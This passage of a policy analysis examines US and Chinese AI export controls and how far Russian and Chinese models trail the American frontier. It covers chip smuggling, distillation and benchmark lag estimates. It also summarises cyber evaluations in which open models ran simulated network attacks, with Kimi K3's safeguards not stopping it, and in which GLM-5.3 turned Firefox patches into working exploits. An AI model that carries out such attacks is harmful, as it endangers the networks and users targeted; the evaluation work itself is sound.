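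ECCN 4E091, the export control on model weights, would have made no difference in the known Russian cases. None of them involved the weights of a closed frontier model, and the rule exempted the published Llama and Qwen models that Russian contractors, hackers and propagandists used or planned to use.

A control of this kind might still delay Russian access to a much stronger model. The absence of Fable from the Russian cases is weak evidence that restrictions on the strongest models work. Fable was on sale for only about two of the nine months that the September report covers, and it had stricter filters and a higher price than older models. Any of these is a more likely explanation for its absence than the export order, which lasted only 18 days.

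### China's draft controls

Many Russian users depend on models that the US government doesn't control. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents designed for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

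According to ChinaTalk, other advanced models would need a licence if they met any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top 10. The licence requirement would cover the weights, unpublished source code and training methods. No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first test. Four meet the second, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The third is very loose, because a model could qualify through its performance, popularity or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts.

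The ministry says the controls should prevent misuse, such as using AI that writes its own malicious code to attack defence systems. They would also protect Chinese companies' know-how. Since 16 October, exporters of the listed technologies have had to register each export in advance, even though the list is still a draft. The public could comment on the draft until 15 November.

Like the American rule, China's proposed controls would exclude technology that is already public. Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that China would offer automatic licences for new open-source work, which let a company go ahead with an export once it has registered it. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that using a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface would generally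 not need a licence.

| | US rule, January 2025 | US order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that need a licence | Closed models with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless a published model used more | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Models with 10²⁶ operations, 2 trillion parameters or a top-10 ranking |
| Published weights | Exempt | Not affected | Exempt if already public; automatic licences for new open-source work |
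| Use over the internet | No new limits | Licence needed for every foreign national | Generally exempt |
| Status | Never enforced; rescinded in November 2026 | Withdrawn on 30 June | Comment period over |

The exemption for public technology covers nearly everything Russian users are known to run. Yandex can keep building on Qwen 3, and a ministry can install a version of Qwen that Alibaba has already published. Russian customers of DeepSeek's hosted service would also keep their access.

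The draft could affect later, larger models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Alibaba announced in September that it would develop models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters. It isn't clear whether publishing the weights of such a model would count as an export. The registration form asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. If so, automatic licensing would probably let most releases through, but Beijing would learn of each one beforehand and could hold it back. That would hardly affect an agency that sorts letters with a model small enough for one graphics card, but it would matter more to Sberbank or Yandex, which need strong models to learn from or build on.

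Installing a covered closed Chinese model on servers abroad would itself count as an export, so a Russian bank that wanted to run one of Alibaba's unpublished models in its own data centre would need Beijing's approval. The draft gives little indication of whether a Russian buyer would get that approval, because its thresholds depend on the model and not on the buyer's country.

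## What the controls have changed in Russia and China

By most measures, China's best open-weight models trail the leading American ones by three to eight months, and Russia's own models are further behind. Supporters of export controls point to these gaps as proof of success, while critics point to how short the Chinese one is. Neither inference holds by itself, because the effect of a control is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

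$$\text{effect} = Y_{\text{with controls}} - Y_{\text{without controls}}$$

The effect of the controls on an outcome, such as a country's lag in months, is the difference between the actual outcome and what it would have been without them. If Chinese developers are six months behind, the controls account for the whole lag if the developers would otherwise have been level, but for none of it if American companies' larger budgets would have put them six months ahead anyway. Researchers can observe only the actual outcome. They have to estimate the outcome without controls from clues such as the country's position before the controls, the progress of a country under milder ones, or what developers say held them up.

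The answer also depends on which outcome is measured. Chip controls could reduce a country's computing power, lower the quality of the models it trains at home, make its AI work slower and more expensive, or limit what its soldiers and spies can do with AI. A change in one of these outcomes need not change the others. For example, the poor quality of domestic models barely affects a ministry that downloads a foreign one.

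### How far behind are Russia's own models?

Estimates of Russia's lag run from six months to five years. The longest, three to five years, came from the government AI headquarters in December 2025. Sokolov notes that this body is affiliated with Moscow's Higher School of Economics. The estimate is hard to believe if it refers only to models, because GigaChat is almost certainly better than both GPT-3, the best-known model in December 2020, and the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI had just launched in December 2022. The estimate makes more sense as a judgment of the whole industry, including its chips and data centres.

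Sberbank's figures are much smaller. In June 2026 its chief executive, German Gref, put Russia six to eight months behind China, and China about half a year behind the United States, RIA Novosti reported. In September he put the gap with China at about six months, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских*. His June figures add up to a lag of 12 to 14 months behind the United States. That conflicts with the Sberbank estimates cited in Veja's *Drones ucranianos atingem maior centro de dados da Rússia*, which put Russia at most nine months behind the leaders in AI in both countries.

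In November Gref presented a new GigaChat and said it was approaching leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek, according to Glavcom's *Війна проти України руйнує амбіції Путіна у сфері штучного інтелекту*, a summary of a New York Times article. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 (CAISI, 2026). If Gref meant that model, a GigaChat that matched it in November 2026 would be roughly 15 months behind the American frontier. Even if Sberbank's claim about its model is accurate, that gap is longer than any that Sberbank has estimated.

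Few independent results exist, and none gives a lag in months. Newsbeast's *Παρά τις φιλοδοξίες του Πούτιν, η Ρωσία μένει πολύ πίσω στην τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports that in December 2025 the highest-placed Russian model ranked 25th on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users judge models' answers, behind older versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. A month earlier, Stanford University had ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries, but Digi24's *De la primul om în spațiu la regres tehnologic* explains that this ranking covers investment and talent, so it doesn't measure how well models perform.

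Russian models do much better on SLAVA, a test of 14,000 questions about Russian history, society and geography. According to CNews, they took the first six places in early 2026, whereas American and Chinese models had been in the top three in November 2024. The results come from a study by ITMO, a St Petersburg university, with specialists from Sber and Yandex taking part. Inc. Russia notes that SLAVA mainly tests local knowledge and doesn't show how well a model can program, do mathematics or help with research. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model would be much use to a team writing guidance software.

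Trade records show that one Indian company alone shipped nearly 1,000 servers with Nvidia H100 chips to Russia in 2024. This contradicts the Czech news channel ČT24, which infers from the quality of Russian models that Moscow doesn't have Nvidia's best chips. ČT24 says the models are weakest at general knowledge, very long documents and hard programming tasks, but a model can be mediocre for many reasons besides missing chips.

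### Which part of the lag is due to chips

Gref told his September audience that the only cause was computing power, which was practically unlimited for Chinese companies but limited for Sberbank. He argues that the developer who can run many experiments in parallel wins. He is right about the experiments, but he has an interest in blaming a shortage of computing power, because he runs Sberbank, whose engineers would otherwise be blamed and which is planning a very expensive supercomputer.

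A shortage of money is an obvious rival explanation. Russian AI companies attracted only about $30 million from investors in 2024, against more than $6 billion for OpenAI alone, Newsbeast reports. Stepan Gershuni, a Russian technology investor quoted in UNIAN's *Війна в Україні фактично "ховає" великі амбіції Росії у сфері ШІ*, thinks a serious competitor would now cost several billion dollars, perhaps tens of billions. He said that Russian business doesn't have that much and that the government seems to be spending its money elsewhere. According to Digi24, the economist Vladislav Inozemtsev adds that Russian companies are afraid to invest in new technology with state support, because a failed project can bring accusations of bribery or embezzlement.

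By a rough calculation, at Russia's actual level of spending, lifting the chip controls would have closed only a small part of the gap between Russia and Microsoft. The amount T1 estimates Russia spent on AI accelerators in 2025 would buy about 23,000 H100s at the Indian route's price of about $32,500 each. If the controls had doubled the price, the same money would have bought 46,000 without them. Microsoft bought nearly 500,000 chips in 2024. Russian companies would probably have spent more in a country at peace, with foreign investors and foreign cloud services, but their lower spending is an effect of the war and of sanctions in general.

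The effects of emigration are harder to separate from those of the controls because both began in the same weeks of 2022. Yury Podorozhny, who helped build Russia's equivalents of Google Maps and Netflix, left shortly after the invasion and now heads AI at a financial technology company in London. Comparing Russian models from before and after February 2022 would confuse the effect of losing people like him with the effect of losing chips. Nobody has published data that would separate them.

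Other limits have nothing to do with sanctions. The ITMO researchers estimate that the Russian-language internet is 10 to 20 times smaller than the world's total, so Russian developers also depend on foreign text. Kurir's *PUTINOV VELIKI PLAN DOŽIVEO TEŽAK UDARAC!* reports, citing The Moscow Times, that Moscow and St Petersburg have about 80 per cent of the country's data centres and that their electricity grids are close to capacity. The Moscow region expected to add 66 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026 instead of the planned 199, so even companies that obtain smuggled servers would still have to find somewhere to run them.

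The Ukrainian strikes are the easiest cause to separate from the others. They came in October 2026, so they can't explain the lag that Gref described in June, though they may explain much of any later lag. The first strike, on 8 October, hit a Yandex site in Sasovo that houses two of the company's three supercomputers, according to The New Indian Express' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*. Strikes hit two more Yandex sites within three days, and a Sberbank site on 14 October. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) think that fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three supercomputers.

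The export controls probably make some of the damage from the fires last longer. Cleaning soot out of the machines could take months, according to Meduza, but replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years because they are so hard to get. After a fire, an American company would have to wait its turn for new chips, whereas Yandex has to find and pay an intermediary willing to risk supplying them.

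Chervonenkis, one of Yandex's supercomputers, ranked 19th in the world before the full-scale invasion, so Russian companies could evidently buy first-rate hardware when they were allowed to. Russian buyers now pay more, wait longer and rely on grey imports, which is good evidence that the controls have affected Russia's access to computing power. The evidence also shows that chips are one of several factors in the quality of Russian models, but it doesn't support Gref's claim that they are the only one.

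### The Chinese gap, by several measures

The strongest open-weight models are nearly all Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a fair guide to the gap between China and the United States. The most recent estimate of that gap is also the smallest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took open-weight models' scores on a combined index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

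Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by more in hacking than overall. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking tasks, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In May the group put the average overall lag since January at four months. Britain's AI Security Institute tested older models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a hacking lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

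Mozilla, which makes Firefox and campaigns for open models, estimated that China's open-weight models are 4.4 months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It based the estimate on the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Open-weight model | What the tests cover | Lag |
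|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Combined index | 93 days; 64 at release |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Best open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | Best since January | Combined index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 months |

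### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from which questions the testers use. Developers can see public tests and may train on similar questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are harder to prepare for. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models lagged by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI found the same difference with a single model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months before it.

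CAISI combined its tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimates the model's ability and the task's difficulty together:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here p is the chance that model i solves task j, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI then rescales ability into points, so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 per cent.

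The individual test results show where those points come from. On one public mathematics test, V4 Pro got 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 100, so both were at or near the maximum score. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 Pro got 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 got 78. An index made up mostly of easy public tests will show little difference between almost any two good models.

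CAISI belongs to a government that wants its restrictions on China to look effective, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have its own agenda. The article mainly disputes CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, because another index shows it holding roughly steady. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it is less likely to have picked ones that suited it. However, the eight-month figure describes one model at one time, so it would be misleading to treat it as fixed.

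The gap between Chinese and American models also varies by task. Developers preferred Kimi K3 to the best American models for building web pages, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind them at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. On 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so on an average of 20. The evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller difference.

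For the same models, the measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model, then drops. A tester who measures at release will always report a smaller lag than one who measures just before the next release.

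The amount of progress made in a month also varies. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's index, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 368. By his dates, the 14-point gap between Ergo and K3.1 Pro corresponds to about three months, as does the 31-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2. In July, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind, and probably six. He thought the lag was shorter than before but that each month now contained more progress.

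All these figures exclude models that American companies haven't released. They also don't adjust for distillation, which has probably shortened the gap by an unknown amount. The chip controls may therefore have hurt Chinese developers more than a short lag suggests, because copying could have offset part of the harm.

### China's computing power

China's data centres have a total capacity of about 30.9 gigawatts, compared with 50.4 in the United States and 1.8 in Russia, according to 24hod.sk's *Rusko zaostáva v umelej inteligencii, Putin varuje pred prenikaním cudzích hodnôt*. But these figures cover data centres of every kind, including those that store photographs and process payments, so China's 61 per cent of the American total greatly overstates its position in AI. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips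 but can't make up for the shortage of advanced chips and memory.

Domestic production covers some of the shortage. Nvidia's B200 does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, against 1,000 trillion for each of the 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips that Huawei hopes to make in 2026:

750,000 × 1,000 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 167,000

If Huawei meets its target, a year's output will have the raw speed of about 167,000 B200s, enough for one or two large American clusters. This comparison overstates Huawei's capacity, because raw speed doesn't account for memory or software. Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by using more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 chips of an earlier model and beats a 72-chip Nvidia system on some measures, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*.

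Smuggling adds more chips, but nobody can measure accurately how many, because court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At $32,500 each, that would be about 4,900 chips, which is useful for a small developer but about 1 per cent of what Microsoft bought in 2024.

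Renting chips may have mattered more to the leading developers than smuggling them. Moonshot prioritises overseas providers when it rents chips for training, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. It has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal, worth nearly as much as the entire smuggling case, for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre.

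### Do the controls bind?

The best evidence that export controls constrain Chinese developers comes from what developers say and do when they lose access to chips. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up for the loss. One of them estimated that Kimi K4 could be delayed until the middle of 2027. Gref's remark that Chinese companies face practically no limits looks wrong, at least for Moonshot.

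Such a delay could widen the gap. If Moonshot kept to its usual pace and released K4 in mid-January 2027, K3.1 Pro would be about 137 days (four and a half months) behind by then. If K4 came out on 1 July instead and no other company published a better open model first, K3.1 Pro would be 303 days (ten months) behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests a gap of up to nine months, which is in the same range.

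These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and the rule on rented computing power had been in force for only a week when Reuters published them. Sources also say that American models have become harder to distil. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' better defences against distillation, and said the computing restrictions could push the release into 2027. According to another, Moonshot has begun to copy from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use.

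In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that defences against distillation slow the smaller updates between flagship models, because developers use other models' answers in the later stages of training. He says limits on rented chips have more effect on the first stage, which a new flagship needs. If he is right, the smaller updates should speed up again once developers find other models to distil, while flagships should still be late. Release dates should show whether this has happened by the end of 2027.

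Even the computing shortage is only partly a result of the controls, since American companies also have far more money and staff. DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian, and leading Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. China would probably have trailed somewhat without the controls. But Qian also says researchers stay away partly because the lack of chips gives them less freedom to try out ideas, so the controls may have caused some of the talent gap.

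### Do they speed up substitutes?

Opponents argue that the controls create the competitor they are meant to hold back. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, which gives Huawei money and experience. Chinese chipmakers and model developers formed an alliance in July 2025 to adapt their products to one another. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been building systems around Huawei's processors, according to Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but thinks China could later be less vulnerable to having its supplies cut off.

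So far, Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips have been slow to arrive. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on Huawei chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year, when it should become clear whether Huawei's systems can run reliably through the long training of a large model. Beijing was also promoting Huawei for its own reasons. Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips, and in August 2025 they warned companies against Nvidia's H20 when Washington was willing to let Nvidia sell it. Some of the switch to Chinese chips would therefore have happened under looser American rules, though probably more slowly.

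Developers who are short of chips can also learn to manage with less. Zhipu says a new design lets GLM-5.4, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times as large. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable small OpenAI model on five of seven tests. Supporters of controls can reply that American developers may adopt any methods that Chinese companies publish and apply them on many more chips, but this reply doesn't cover experience that stays inside those companies.

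The cost to American companies is harder to estimate. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, it can sell the chips that don't go to China to other customers, and the immediate loss is small. The loss grows if supply catches up with demand, or if Chinese engineers get used to writing software for Huawei's chips and don't return to Nvidia's. The November 2026 rule has also spread the cost to other markets. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. This may also have stopped sales to customers there who had no connection with China.

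The two sides are partly talking about different years. On present evidence, controls on large amounts of computing power slow Chinese training in 2026 and 2027. The claim that they will leave China with a stronger chip industry in 2030 is a forecast, and its accuracy depends more on Huawei's factories than on anything model tests can measure. Both claims are harder to check because Washington kept changing what companies could sell to China and left the rental of computing power unrestricted for four years.

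### Weaker training, much the same use

A Russian agency doesn't have to use a Russian model. It will usually take the best one it can get, so its lag behind the frontier is the smallest of those on offer:

$$L_{\text{agency}} = \min\left(L_{\text{home}},\ L_{\text{open}} + d,\ L_{\text{hosted}}\right)$$

L_home is the lag of the best domestic model, L_open is the lag of the best open-weight model the agency can run, d is the time it takes to install that model, and L_hosted is the lag of any hosted model the agency can reach. Suppose the domestic model is 14 months behind, the open one is five months behind and installation takes three months. Using the open model, the agency is eight months behind. If tighter chip controls set the domestic model back by another year, they have slowed Russian training as intended, but the agency is still eight months behind.

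Tigran Khudaverdyan, a member of Yandex's management board, said in September 2026 that Russia could fall "catastrophically" behind if it gave up open models, according to RTVI. Even software that Russia registers as domestic may depend on foreign work. Dnes.bg reports that the first AI assistant for civil servants in the national software register runs on open-source programs by American developers, including Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own machine.

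Chip controls can still limit use when the agency lacks the hardware for the best open model. The measured lags assume that the user can run the model at full size. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leader on a combined index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. Its suggested configuration for Kimi K3 lists at least 64 AI chips. A Russian ministry with one or two servers would be further behind than the three-month lag Raschka measured. It would not be many years behind, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the frontier models of a year or less before.

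A model can be useful for military and intelligence work without being the best available, as long as it can do the job. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are well behind the best American models at hacking, but they may be good enough for an intelligence service that wants to break into a badly maintained network. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once somebody had given it a way in. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

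Battlefield AI depends even less on frontier models. Sokolov describes how Rubicon, a Russian drone unit, combines intercepted radio signals with AI to locate Ukrainian drone operators, whom Russian artillery then attacks. He thinks Russia is losing the AI race because it can't smuggle in enough hardware, but that it has still fielded systems that matter in the war. Both can be true because locating a radio signal takes far less computing power than training a language model.

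Controls on China may therefore limit Russian agencies more than further controls on Russia would. If controls delay the next models from Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba by six months, everyone who downloads them, including Yandex and the ministries, waits six months longer. The delay would matter most to a hacking group that had lost its Claude accounts and wanted an open model of similar strength.
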